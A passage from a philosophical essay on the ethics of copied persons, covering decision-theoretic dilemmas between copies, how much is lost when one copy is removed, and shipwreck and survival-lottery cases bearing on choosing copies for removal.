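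It is less clear why Copy 3 can say that Copy 7's choice depends on hers. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional theory as causal theory with two changes. The agent chooses a rule for deciding instead of an act, and she uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. The first change alone doesn't produce cooperation, since Copy 3's rule has no physical effect on Copy 7's. The second would need something like a formal theory of logical causation. Somebody would also have to say which parts of the two women's thinking count as the same function after a year apart, whereas it is clear what two computers running the same program have in common.

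### When Copy 7 has already spared you

Now suppose a nurse truthfully tells Copy 3 that Copy 7 has already chosen to spare her. Copy 3 gets 6.5 if she spares Copy 7 in return and 9.6 if she attacks. She should still attack under causal theory, and now she should under evidential theory too, because the chance that Copy 7 spared her is 1 whatever she does. Her choice was evidence of Copy 7's choice only while she didn't know what Copy 7 had done.

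The difference is that the nurse has told Copy 3 what Copy 7 chose, not that Copy 7 chose first. Hofstadter argued that you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in front of you in sealed envelopes, because your own reasoning is still a guide to what is inside. Copy 3 no longer needs that guide. She also has information that Copy 7 lacked when she chose, so the two can follow the same rule and reach different answers, just as two calculators do when given different sums.

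However, Copy 7 may have known that the nurse would tell Copy 3. She could then have predicted how Copy 3 would respond to the news by asking how she would respond to it herself. If the answer was "attack", sparing Copy 3 would have got Copy 7 killed, so she would have attacked instead. So if Copy 7 did know, Copy 3 hears good news only because copies like her respond to it peacefully.

The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. A driver who is very good at reading people will rescue a man from the desert only if she thinks he will pay her once they reach town. In town, he would be richer if he kept his money. A functional theorist pays, because the driver's decision depended on whether he was the sort of person who would. A functional theorist in Copy 3's position would also spare Copy 7, provided that Copy 7's choice depended in the same way on what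 Copy 3 would do. If Copy 7 spared Copy 3 on a whim, or because the door was stuck, the argument gives Copy 3 no reason to do the same.

### When only you can attack

Suppose instead that the clinic tosses a coin and gives the winner a knife while the other copy is asleep. Copy 3 wins. However alike the two are, her attacking is no evidence that Copy 7 will attack too, because Copy 7 isn't choosing anything. Copy 3 gets 9.6 by attacking and 6.5 by sparing Copy 7, so she should attack according to both causal and evidential decision theory.

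The comparison looks different before the toss. Consider two policies that might govern both copies:

- whoever gets the knife spares the other: each copy gets 6.5
- whoever gets the knife attacks: each copy has an even chance of 9.6 or 0, which averages 4.8

If one decision settles the policy for both copies, sparing the other is better. Ruth could have made that decision on Sunday. Even a causal theorist who cared equally about two future copies would have asked the clinic to lock up its knives, because the lock would physically affect both.

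The case is different if each copy chooses only her own policy. If Copy 3 wins the toss, a policy of attacking gets her 9.6 instead of 6.5, and if she loses, her policy makes no difference. The twin dilemma therefore still arises, but before the toss. For an evidential theorist, the choice then depends on the chance p that the two adopt the same policy. A policy of sparing gives Copy 3 an expected output of (6.5 + 6.5p)/2, and a policy of attacking gives her (9.6 + 6.5(1 − p))/2. Sparing is better if p is above 9.6/13, or about 0.74. That threshold is a little lower than the 0.80 she needed when both could attack, but it still requires the two copies to be likely to choose alike.

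Peace's advantage over attacking, 6.5 to 4.8, also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose each copy's output equaled the units she had left after her upkeep of 8. Two copies would produce 42 each, and one survivor would produce 92. A policy of attacking would then average 46, so a self-interested copy who didn't know her role would prefer it to peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the relevant test for symmetric games, which is whether the reward for mutual cooperation is at least half the sum of the lone defector's payoff and the victim's. The payoffs in this example fail that test, though the copies' original payoffs pass it.

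### Is there a reason to keep to the policy?

Suppose Ruth chose the peaceful policy on Sunday but forgot to have the knives locked up. Copy 3 is now holding one. She will lose 3.1 units of output a day by keeping to the policy, and she knows she will never be the one asleep.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai originated, she should keep to it. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before she learned her situation, and does not revise it afterwards. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the attitude of an agent who doesn't yet know which copy she is as "You're all your copies at once", and gives the example of counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for money, and on heads it gives you a larger sum if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays on tails, even though she knows she will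 get nothing for it, because the policy of paying does better on average across both outcomes. Copy 3 would give up her 3.1 for the same kind of reason.

Hofstadter defended a similar resolve in a game where each of twenty players may claim a billion dollars, but nobody gets the money if more than one player claims it. The best plan is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and make a claim only if one particular face comes up. A player who rolls a different face will be tempted to claim anyway, since she has nothing to lose. Hofstadter argued that if she would do that, she never really decided to abide by the die.

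That seems right about what it is to make a decision, but it doesn't tell a player why she shouldn't change her mind. Copy 3 might also point out that Ruth, not she, made the decision on Sunday, when Ruth's self-interest covered both of the people she would become. Copy 3's self-interest covers only herself. The egoist in the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* has the same conflict, and the commenter who invented him concludes that he would want to change himself into another kind of agent before being copied. This gives Ruth a good reason to alter her copies' values, or to buy a lock, but it gives Copy 3 no reason to act as though Ruth had done so. In the essay, Wei Dai leaves open whether people should freeze their selfish values as they are or rewind them to what they were before experience made them selfish. A copy who rewound her values to Sunday would put the knife down,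 but she would no longer be the selfish agent we began with.

A causal theorist might still think that a principle about plans counts against attacking. As *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains, the simplest argument for taking both boxes is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle supports a similar one for sequences of choices. Even if he is right, Copy 3 can attack without violating the principle about sequences. Her choices harm only Copy 7, so no other sequence open to her would have given her more than 9.6.

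I think a purely self-interested copy who knows her role therefore has a reason to keep to the policy only if she already accepts an updateless theory. If she doesn't, the 4.8 is an average over two people, and she no longer cares about one of them.

### Linked choices, a shared self, and a claim

Copy 3 might have other reasons to spare Copy 7 besides the link between their choices. She might think of Copy 7 as herself in another room. She would then add up their outputs, so peace would be worth 13.0 to her and killing Copy 7 only 9.6. She would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and she would have reason to spare Copy 7 even if their choices were uncorrelated. She would therefore do so even after the nurse's news, and even with the only knife in her hand.

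This way of thinking also has less welcome results. If Copy 7 attacked, Copy 3 would let herself be killed, since one survivor produces 9.6 and two fighting copies produce 8.2 in total. If output rose in proportion to resources, she would kill Copy 7, because one survivor would produce 92 and the pair only 84. She would regard this as a sacrifice within her own life, but Copy 7, who would die, might disagree.

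Copy 7 might instead have a claim, as a separate person, that Copy 3 not kill her. This claim would forbid Copy 3 to kill her for 92 units of output as much as for 9.6, but it wouldn't normally forbid Copy 3 to defend herself if Copy 7 attacked. Copy 7 could perhaps waive the claim by consenting to be killed, though her consent wouldn't remove a correlation between their decisions.

Only this last reason is a duty owed to Copy 7. If Copy 3 spares Copy 7 because their choices are linked, she is protecting her own output, and if she spares Copy 7 as part of herself, she is protecting what she takes to be her own life. Suppose the clinic lowers its estimate of the probability that the two will choose alike from 0.85 to 0.75. An evidential theorist who cared only about her own output would now attack, even though Copy 7's claim not to be killed would be unchanged.

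## How much is lost when one of several copies is removed?

If someone kills Copy 7, nine women with her memories, training and love of Anna are still alive. A defender of trimming might conclude that little or nothing is lost. This claim is easiest to test in a case where the copies never diverge.

### A hundred copies of one world

Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks the reader to imagine that all of humanity lives in a computer simulation. A hundred identical copies of it run on separate servers and will almost certainly stay synchronised until the end of the universe. The organisation that maintains the servers has nearly run out of money, and you must choose what it does:

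- Plan A: it shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running for good.
- Plan B: it bets its remaining money at odds of 99 to 1. If it wins, all 100 copies keep running. If it loses, all 100 stop.

The bet is fair, so the chance of winning is 1 in 100. If each copy has a value of 1 and values add up, plan A is worth 1 and plan B is worth 0.01 × 100, which is also 1. The organisation follows a version of utilitarianism and is indifferent between the plans. Wei Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would too. His intuition is that extra identical copies add little value, so destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives.

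The preference for A proves less than that. Let V(n) be the value of n running copies. Someone who goes by expected value prefers A whenever V(1) is greater than 0.01 × V(100), that is, whenever a hundred copies are worth less than a hundred times as much as one. They could still be worth 95 times as much. We could learn more by changing the odds. If you would give up one certain copy only for at least an even chance of a hundred, you value the hundred at twice the one, so the other 99 together are worth as much to you as the first. If you thought the other 99 were worth nothing, you would refuse any bet that you could lose.

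One commenter on the essay suggested that people choose A because they dislike risk, since a cautious person often takes a certain gain over a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another replied that people are cautious about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. If caution about copies works the same way, explaining the choice by caution assumes that the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, which is what we wanted to find out. The reply is correct about standard decision theory, but some people may dislike risk for its own sake. We could check this by replacing the copies with a hundred worlds full of different people. If someone would still rather save one world for certain, their choice doesn't express a view about duplicates.

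Plan B will also probably end the human race, and people may choose A because they fear that. One commenter therefore supposed that someone else is running another 50 copies whose future is secure. Indifference between A and B then seemed more reasonable to the commenter. The commenter also considered a plan C, switching off all the servers and spending the money on a good time, and still preferred both A and B to it. The table gives the average value of each plan under three views of what n copies are worth.

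| Value of n copies | A | B | A, with 50 elsewhere | B, with 50 elsewhere | C, with 50 elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n (every copy counts in full) | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| √n (each copy adds less than the last) | 1 | 0.1 | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.07 |
| 1 (extra copies add nothing) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, A is ten times as good as B when there are no other copies, but hardly better once 50 are safe. So the fear of losing everyone may explain much of A's appeal. Comparing A and B with 50 copies safe doesn't show what a copy is worth, though, because the two plans come out equal both if every copy counts in full and if extra copies count for nothing. Plan C does separate these views, because if extra copies added nothing, there would be no reason to keep the servers on for the sake of the people inside. Anyone who objects to C must think those people count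 for something.

Another commenter pointed out that your own simulation has a 1% chance of surviving under either plan. A copy that cares only about its own survival (an indexical goal) therefore has no reason to prefer A, but copies with the impartial goal that at least one of them survives should choose A, because it guarantees this. One dissenter chose B, arguing that A kills 99 for certain and that everyone who votes for it secretly hopes to be the one left, while B is a heroic gamble that all the copies take together. Since an average of 99 copies stop under either plan, this argument may be a reason to share the danger, but it doesn't show that B loses less.

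If surviving copies make up for lost ones, copies of us in other quantum branches or other possible worlds should too, and we shouldn't much mind dying. Wei Dai knew of no theory that explains why our intuition doesn't extend to those copies. In November 2025 he linked to the essay from *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems that he thinks may need further explanation to a wider audience.

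### One experience or two?

You might also prefer plan A because you think a hundred synchronised brains share a single experience. Bostrom calls this view Unification. According to the opposite view, Duplication, two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences that feel exactly alike. He leaves aside whether there are also two persons, since one person might have two such experiences at once.

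Suppose the clinic painlessly stops nine of Ruth's ten copies before the doors open. If Unification is true, there is one stream of experience both before and afterwards. If Duplication is true, nine tenths of the women's experience has stopped.

Bostrom argues for Duplication from the ethics of pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be less wrong if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. He finds this far-fetched. Such a copy may well exist. If the universe is infinite and random processes occasionally produce brains, every possible human brain state occurs somewhere whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Your brain might stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain had already been through.

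His other argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 degrees, but we can still trust our reading because nearly everyone who takes the measurement gets the true value. Under Unification, each precise experience exists only once, however many brains have it, and there are presumably as many precise experiences of reading "3.1" as of reading "2.7". Experiences of the true reading would then be no more common than experiences of the false one, so our own reading would be weak evidence of the actual temperature.

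A defender of Unification could look for another way to avoid these consequences, or accept some of them. One commenter on Wei Dai's essay doesn't share Bostrom's intuition about torture and regards two synchronised copies as one individual in two places. But the argument from an infinite universe is a problem for anyone who thinks a surviving copy makes up for a death, because every murder victim in such a universe has a surviving duplicate somewhere, and nobody thinks this excuses murder. The defender of trimming needs to explain why a duplicate in the next room is different. A comment under the essay suggests that our intuition covers only copies that are fairly near each other, but it gives no reason why distance should matter.

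Another doubt comes from a forum discussion called *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, where a commenter argues that running two identical simulations is no better than running one on a computer with transistors twice the normal size. On this view, both use more material to do the same computation, and thicker transistors would not give the simulated person any extra life.

To explain how one stream of experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire, does the same to the other components, and carries the two halves to different cities, where they run the same program as separate computers. The second stream begins when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to different inputs by itself, which the two halves of a thick transistor can't do. The same reasoning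 suggests that someone who removed the insulation would reduce two streams to one without switching anything off.

More recently, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively proposed that running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once.

### Is a repeated life worth as much as a new one?

Even if ten synchronised copies have ten experiences, the tenth may not be as valuable as the first. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) imagines that Alice, Bob and some other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact. There is just enough time to scan them, after which we can either simulate the rest of Alice's life N times or simulate N different people once each. The simulations are sealed off from the world and from each other, so the only reason to run them is that the lives are good in themselves.

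If each life has value V and values add up, both plans are worth NV. Repeating Alice would probably be cheaper, since it takes only one scan, so we should apparently prefer it. Kent finds this hard to accept. He distinguishes two views that oppose it:

- Replication inferiority: living Alice's life N times is worth less than N different lives.
- Replication futility: living Alice's life N times is worth no more than living it once.

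Kent still feels the intuition behind the first view. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less good than one with a billion different people. He would be happy to get an extra year of life, but hardly any happier to learn that the same year would also run in other simulations. He admits that the usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't apply here. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because we get tired of oranges, but nobody outside meets the Alices, and no Alice remembers having lived before. He also suggests that it may seem unjust to give Alice N lives and Bob none.

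A taste for variety and a sense of justice are good reasons to create Bob instead of a second Alice, but weaker reasons to think that little is lost by ending an existing copy. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay compared the simulations to a hundred copies of a text from a lost culture, where saving one copy saves the text. This makes sense for books, which exist for their readers and lose nothing themselves when burned. But a reply pointed out that the simulations in Wei Dai's case exist for the benefit of the people inside them.

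Kent also considers imperfect copies. Suppose a glitch once or twice changes the shade of a single pixel in what Alice sees, with no later effects. The change can hardly make much difference to the value of her life. So if an identical repeat adds nothing, a nearly identical repeat must add almost nothing. On this view, the value lost by removing a copy grows gradually as that copy diverges from the others.

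Unification implies a more abrupt change. When the ten women see the numbers on their doors, one stream of experience becomes ten. If the clinic stopped nine of the copies a minute before that, it would end no stream of experience, but if it stopped them a minute after, it would end nine.

The gradual view also has a problem. If similar lives are worth less together, then people who happen to live alike might count for less than people who don't. Kent suggests treating any two present human lives as so different that the problem never arises, and warns that people could use arguments about similarity to dehumanise groups they dislike. His suggestion is harder to apply to Ruth's copies. After a week apart they would be more alike than any two people have ever been, yet each would have had a week the others knew nothing about.

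### An hour, a year and a new attachment

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about a future economy of emulations, compares ending a short-lived copy to forgetting an evening. Suppose Copy 7 spends three hours on drawings for the bridge, and the clinic ends her life while she sleeps. Ruth could have done the drawings herself and taken a drug that erased her memory of those hours. Either way, the drawings are done by morning, somebody wakes up with all of Ruth's earlier memories, and nobody remembers doing the work. We wouldn't say the drug had killed Ruth, so perhaps we shouldn't say Copy 7 has died.

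Parfit used a similar comparison, but his made forgetting look worse rather than deletion look better. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for a while but erased his memory of the last half-hour before he slept. He wrote that, during that half-hour, his relation to himself the next day was in some respects like a relation to another person.

The two evenings still differ, because the woman who takes the drug wakes up in the morning and may retain something of the evening even though she can't recall it. If she lost confidence in her design, she may feel uneasy about it the next day without knowing why. Nothing that happened to Copy 7 that evening affects Copy 3 in this way.

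The two women would also feel differently at midnight. Copy 7 may be annoyed to hear that she will forget the evening, but terrified to hear that she won't wake up and Copy 3 will. Someone who agrees with Hanson could say that her fear is a leftover from a world in which nobody had copies. That may be so, but a commenter on Wei Dai's essay said the same about the intuition that favours plan A. If our feelings about copies are unreliable, that includes the feeling that little is lost.

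The comparison with forgetting is less reassuring after a year, when Copy 7 speaks Portuguese, has new friends and has changed her mind about the pier. An accident that erased a year of someone's memory would be a serious injury, and a person who erased it on purpose would probably go to prison. So even if deletion were only forgetting, deleting Copy 7 against her will would no longer be a minor harm. Deletion also takes more from her than amnesia would. A woman who had lost a year of memory could read her diary, see her friends again and go on with her life, but Copy 3 would be reading about somebody else if she read Copy 7's diary.

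A new attachment can matter more than the time since copying. Suppose Copy 7 marries a man three months after copying. If she then lost her memory, she wouldn't recognise her husband, but they might be able to start again. If the clinic killed her, he would be a widower. Copy 3 looks and talks like his wife, but she has never met him. Copy 7's wish to grow old with him is also indexical, meaning that it is about her in particular, so Copy 3 couldn't fulfil it for her even by marrying him.

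Attachments can form faster than that. A copy who has been awake for an hour may have promised a frightened patient that she will come back in the morning. The promise is hers, and none of the other nine copies knows about it.

### Three kinds of loss

When someone kills Copy 7, the world may lose something of value, Copy 7 may lose her future, and the killer may violate her right not to be killed. These usually occur together, so we seldom need to separate them, but the differences are easier to see when there are copies.

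Surviving copies can reduce only the loss to the world. Copy 3 can finish Copy 7's drawings, and Anna still has nine mothers. The world may even gain, since a pool of six gets more work done on the bridge than a pool of ten. If replication futility is true, the world also loses little when a life ends that is almost exactly like others that continue. But as Copy 7 develops her own skills and friendships, the others become worse replacements for her.

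The loss to Copy 7 herself doesn't shrink in the same way. Suppose that only she and Copy 3 are left and that each has 40 years to live. If the clinic kills Copy 7, she loses her 40 years and Copy 3 gains none, so the total life ahead of them falls from 80 years to 40.

Kent found a related gap in Parfit's view that division is about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit wrote that "Two does not equal zero," but whether he thought that two equals one is less clear. He noted that the two resulting lives would together be twice as long as his own remaining life, and allowed that this might make division better than ordinary survival. But he didn't explain why the extra years count for so little in his conclusion. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit was inclined towards something like replication futility.

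But Parfit was writing from the point of view of the person who is about to divide. On Sunday, Ruth might not care much whether she will have nine successors or ten, because each of them has Relation R to her. On Monday, only Copy 7's own later self will have that relation to Copy 7, so Copy 7 can lose her whole future in a death that removes only a tenth of Ruth's.

The wrong done to Copy 7 is also distinct from the loss of her future. If an unnoticed heart defect would kill her within the hour and Copy 3 smothers her now, she loses very little time, but Copy 3 still violates her right not to be killed. If she is healthy and a falling roof beam kills her, she may lose 40 years without anyone wronging her. Copy 7's willingness to be killed might bear on whether she has given up her right, but it wouldn't reduce how much life she loses.

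Many philosophers think that such rights limit what we may do to produce a better total. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, about 56% of respondents accepted or leaned towards not pushing a man off a bridge to save five people on the track below, and 22% accepted or leaned towards pushing him. Someone who rejects killing one man to save five could hardly accept killing four unwilling women to get a bridge built sooner.

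Having a twin does not seem to weaken this right. Killing one of two identical twins is murder, just as killing an only child is. Bostrom and Shulman propose that beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Copy 7, who came out of a machine, would then have the same status as a woman who was born in the ordinary way.

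One commenter on Wei Dai's essay proposed a rule that could weaken the essay's argument. Everyone would get one vote and one unit of moral weight at birth, and copies would have to share what their ancestor had, so that people couldn't multiply their influence by copying themselves. Each of Ruth's ten copies might then have a tenth of a unit, and if Copy 7's share passed to the others when she died, the total wouldn't change. The rule solves a real problem about voting, but it doesn't follow that ten copies should share one person's protection from being killed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies even though the copies have the same moral status as anyone else.

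### Has anybody died?

Some people would say that nobody has died, so Copy 7 hasn't lost her future and nobody has violated her right to life. A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* imagines a teleporter that makes 50 copies of a traveller as backups and destroys 49 once it confirms that the journey succeeded. The commenter doesn't think this is like killing the traveller 49 times, because the copies contain the same information and each one destroyed matters only to the extent that it differs from the one that remains.

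Philosophers disagree even about a teleporter that makes only one copy. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe a survey that put 100 questions to around 2,000 philosophers in 2020. One question asked whether a person who goes through a teletransporter that rebuilds her from new matter survives or dies. Another asked the same about someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. PhilPapers gives these results, in which respondents could accept more than one answer:

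| | Survival | Death | Other | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

*Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) discusses an earlier survey in which 337 of 931 philosophers chose survival on the teletransporter question and 290 chose death. PhilPapers warns against comparing the two surveys' figures directly, because the surveys covered different populations.

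Neither question covers a copy who dies while another lives on. Philosophers who think the teletransporter kills the traveller would presumably deny that Copy 7 survives as Copy 3. Those who think the traveller survives could also deny it, because Copy 3 doesn't carry on Copy 7's life the way the person who steps out of the teletransporter carries on the traveller's. So the share of philosophers who would say that Copy 7 lives on in Copy 3 is probably smaller than the 35% who believe in survival by teletransporter.

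The claim that "nobody has died" is most convincing in Wei Dai's case, where the copies would have stayed synchronised for good. Every experience that the 99 would have had still occurs in the one that remains. If Duplication is true, each experience occurs 99 fewer times, but no thought or conversation disappears from the world. Ruth's copies are also synchronised before the doors open, but they are about to diverge, so stopping nine of them then prevents nine different lives, one of which would have included the ferryman.

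Once the copies have diverged, someone who says that nobody dies when one is removed must think of Ruth as one person leading ten lives in ten bodies. Ending one of those lives may still wrong her, just as a surgeon wrongs a patient by taking a healthy kidney without permission, even though the patient survives. If there is only one Ruth, the clinic would need her permission before ending one of her lives.

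Suppose the clinic asks the women for consent, and nine say yes while Copy 7 says no. If they are all Ruth, then Ruth has both agreed and refused, and the clinic doesn't know what she wants. A majority vote wouldn't establish her consent, because a patient who is torn about an operation hasn't consented just because she leans towards it. It is much simpler to say that nine women have agreed and one has refused.

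## How may copies be chosen for removal when there is not enough for all?

Each of the ten copies of Ruth needs 8 units a day to stay alive, so a supply of 100 is enough for all of them. If the supply falls to 60 and they share it equally, each gets 6 and all ten die, but seven could live if the other three got nothing. Sailors adrift in open boats have faced similar choices, and courts in America and England have judged what they did.

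### Two lifeboats

In 1841 the *William Brown* struck an iceberg 250 miles from land. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the crew and about half the passengers got into two boats, and the other 31 passengers went down with the ship. One of the boats was leaking and overloaded. About a day later, in heavy rain and a rough sea, its crew threw 16 passengers overboard, but no crew members. A passing ship picked up everyone else the next morning.

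Alexander Holmes was the only one of these sailors found in Philadelphia, so he alone stood trial, for manslaughter. His lawyers argued that nobody could draw lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that men in such danger return to a state of nature, in which a sailor has no special duties. In *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Baldwin told the jury that killing can be lawful when the peril is instant and overwhelming and the only choice is to kill or die. He said that two people who owe each other no special duty may struggle for the only means of safety, but a sailor must protect his passengers, even in a lifeboat. The crew could keep as many sailors as they needed to work the boat, but the other sailors had no right to save themselves at the passengers' expense.

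Baldwin thought that people in equal positions who can see the disaster coming should consult each other and draw lots, and he could think of no more humane or just method. If the loser resisted, he thought the others could use force. The jury convicted Holmes but recommended mercy, and he got six months in prison and a $20 fine.

*Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884) concerned three men and a boy of seventeen, Richard Parker, who were adrift in an open boat after their yacht sank. They had two tins of turnips and caught one small turtle. On the nineteenth day Dudley proposed drawing lots, but one of the men, Brooks, refused, and nobody asked Parker. The next day Dudley killed Parker with Stephens's agreement, and the three men fed on his body until a ship found them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died without eating him, that Parker would probably have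 died first, and that there was no greater need to kill him than any of the others.

In R v Dudley and Stephens (1884), the judges ruled that two shipwrecked sailors had committed murder when they killed a cabin boy for food. Lord Coleridge held that people may kill an attacker to save themselves, but may not kill an innocent person to do so. He asked how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives: "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" He also objected that a plea of necessity lets the person who profits from the killing decide whether it was necessary. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown commuted the sentences to six months' imprisonment.

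Drawing lots would meet only some of Coleridge's objections. A draw doesn't require comparing people's worth, and it doesn't favour the person who suggests it. But the frightened people involved still decide when to hold it, and they might do so the day before a ship arrives. Baldwin answered that a jury should decide afterwards whether the killing had been necessary. Coleridge found Baldwin's reasoning "somewhat strange" and described it as a proposal to vote by ballot, although Baldwin had recommended a lottery. Coleridge's reasoning gives little basis for allowing lots, but Dudley and Stephens never drew any, so he didn't have to rule on the killing of someone who had lost a fair draw.

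Ruth's copies have no duty to one another like a sailor's duty to passengers, so Baldwin would presumably tell them to draw lots. They would usually have time to do so, because a clinic can count its stores. But on 100 units a day, neither judge would let them kill anyone, since nobody is starving and the only benefit would be extra work. The lifeboat cases become relevant when the supply falls below 80 units. Even then, Baldwin's two people were in danger because of an accident neither had caused, whereas all ten women remember deciding to become ten.

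### What is the lottery worth to each copy?

Some copies might want a lottery even when nobody is starving. Suppose the supply is 100 units again and each copy cares only about her own output. If all ten stay, each produces 1.41 units of work a day. Total output is highest with six copies, and if four die by lot, each survivor produces 2.94. Each copy has a 60% chance of surviving the draw, so if death counts as 0, her expected output is 0.6 × 2.94, or 1.77, a quarter more than she produces now.

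Counting death as 0 means she is indifferent between dying and living through a day in which she produces nothing. Ruth was afraid of dying, so this is probably wrong for her copies. If death counts as −d instead, the lottery is worth 1.77 − 0.4d, which is above 1.41 only if d is less than about 0.88.

If d is higher than that, the copies might still prefer a lottery with fewer deaths. The table gives the expected value for each copy.

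| Value of death | All ten stay | One dies | Two die | Four die |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.57 |
| −1 | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| −2 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

Once d is above about 1.73, a copy would refuse even the lottery in which only one of them dies.

The case for this lottery therefore depends almost entirely on d, and we can't calculate d from the amount of food or work. A decision theorist would find it by asking Ruth which gambles she would accept. Her d is below 0.88 if she would take a 40% risk of death to roughly double her daily output, and above 0.88 if she would refuse. So the calculation doesn't give her a reason to enter the lottery, because we need to know whether she would enter before we can do the calculation. Most people would probably refuse, and would also refuse a 10% risk of death for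 a quarter more output.

On 60 units a day, all ten copies die without a draw. A draw for seven places gives each a 70% chance of living, which is better however bad death is, so the value of d no longer matters.

### Better prospects for all, death for some

The argument for both lotteries is that they improve everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will lose. *The Survival Lottery* (Harris 1975) makes a similar argument about strangers. Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless one gets a new heart and the other new lungs. They propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients and no other organs are available, a computer would pick a healthy person at random and doctors would kill him. Since the scheme would save more people than it killed, everyone might have a better chance of reaching old age. Y and Z answer the objection that it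 is wrong to kill the innocent by pointing out that they are innocent too.

Harris thought the most promising objection was that people have a right to defend themselves, though he found it paradoxical to use this right against a scheme that makes everybody safer. J. G. Hanink, quoted in Harris (1978), objected instead that Y and Z can't have a donor killed without intending his death, while a doctor can fail to save Y and Z without intending theirs. Harris's patients had already replied that they only want the organs and would be delighted with artificial ones. The copies could likewise say that they only want Copy 7's food and would gladly pause her instead. This reply seems too easy, because a man who poisons his aunt for her money could also say that he would rather have got it another way.

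Even if Harris is right, his argument supports only the lottery on 60 units a day. His scheme kills some people so that more can live, but on 100 units a day four women would die so that the others could get more work done.

Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, thought that voluntary membership would answer the charge of unfairness, but that the scheme would reward carelessness. People who could count on getting a stranger's heart would have less reason to look after their own. A lottery among copies would similarly reward those who make more copies of themselves. Suppose there are six emulations and enough computing power for six, and Copy 3 makes four more copies of herself. Four of the ten must now be removed by lot, so each of the other five original members has a 40% chance of dying. But Copy 3 and her new copies make up five of the ten, so at least one of them is certain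 to survive, and on average they take three of the six places. The others could prevent this by making those five draw among themselves for Copy 3's one place.

The lottery looks different ex post, when everyone knows the result. On 100 units a day, each of the six winners gains 1.5 units of output and each of the four losers is about to die. Copy 7, one of the losers, can complain that none of the winners would have lost anything comparable if no one had been removed. Parfit (1978) supports her in *Innumerate Ethics* with the principle that if one person faces a much greater harm than the others, we may think we should help her first because she would be the worst off. The winners can reply that Copy 7 would have kept her extra output if she had won. This may show that she is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they may kill her. Her complaint is weaker on 60 units, because she and all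 the winners would have died without the draw.

Even a fair draw may not give the loser a reason she can accept. Bernard Williams, quoted in Goodwin (2005), suggested we should see randomness in such events as "a reminder that some situations lie beyond justification".

### Does it matter how many survive?

Suppose six copies are left, with 40 units a day between them. Copy 7 has an illness and needs all 40 to live, while copies 1 to 5 need 8 each. Lawlor describes a case with the same structure in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, where David needs all of a drug and five other people need a fifth of it each. Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* proposes tossing a coin. Ben Bradley suggests that Taurek relied on the principle that each person should get the greatest chance of survival that everyone can have equally, which here is 50%.

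Taurek argued that David may use the drug to save himself, and that whatever is permissible for David is permissible for us. Parfit replied that David's permission is agent-relative. David may give priority to his own life, but it doesn't follow that a stranger may give David's life the same priority. Taurek also refused to add up the losses of different people, since nobody suffers the total. Parfit answered that fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each.

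This dispute depends partly on whether the copies count as one person or several. If all six are one person, even Taurek should add up their losses, because those losses all fall within one life. Only someone who regards the copies as separate people can use his argument for tossing a coin.

The principle behind the coin is to give everyone the greatest equal chance of survival, so it also counts against removing anyone from a pool that has enough food. On 100 units a day, that chance is 100% and everyone stays. On 60 units it is 70%, with seven of the ten women kept. A pool of four would produce twice as much as a pool of seven on 60 units, but each woman would have only a 40% chance of living.

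John Broome's theory of fairness gives a similar result. As Sharadin explains it in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If the good is indivisible, a lottery substitutes for satisfying each claim in part. Food is divisible, and 100 units give ten women with equal claims 10 each, so they don't need a lottery. With 60 units, equal shares would keep nobody alive, so they have to allocate seven places instead.

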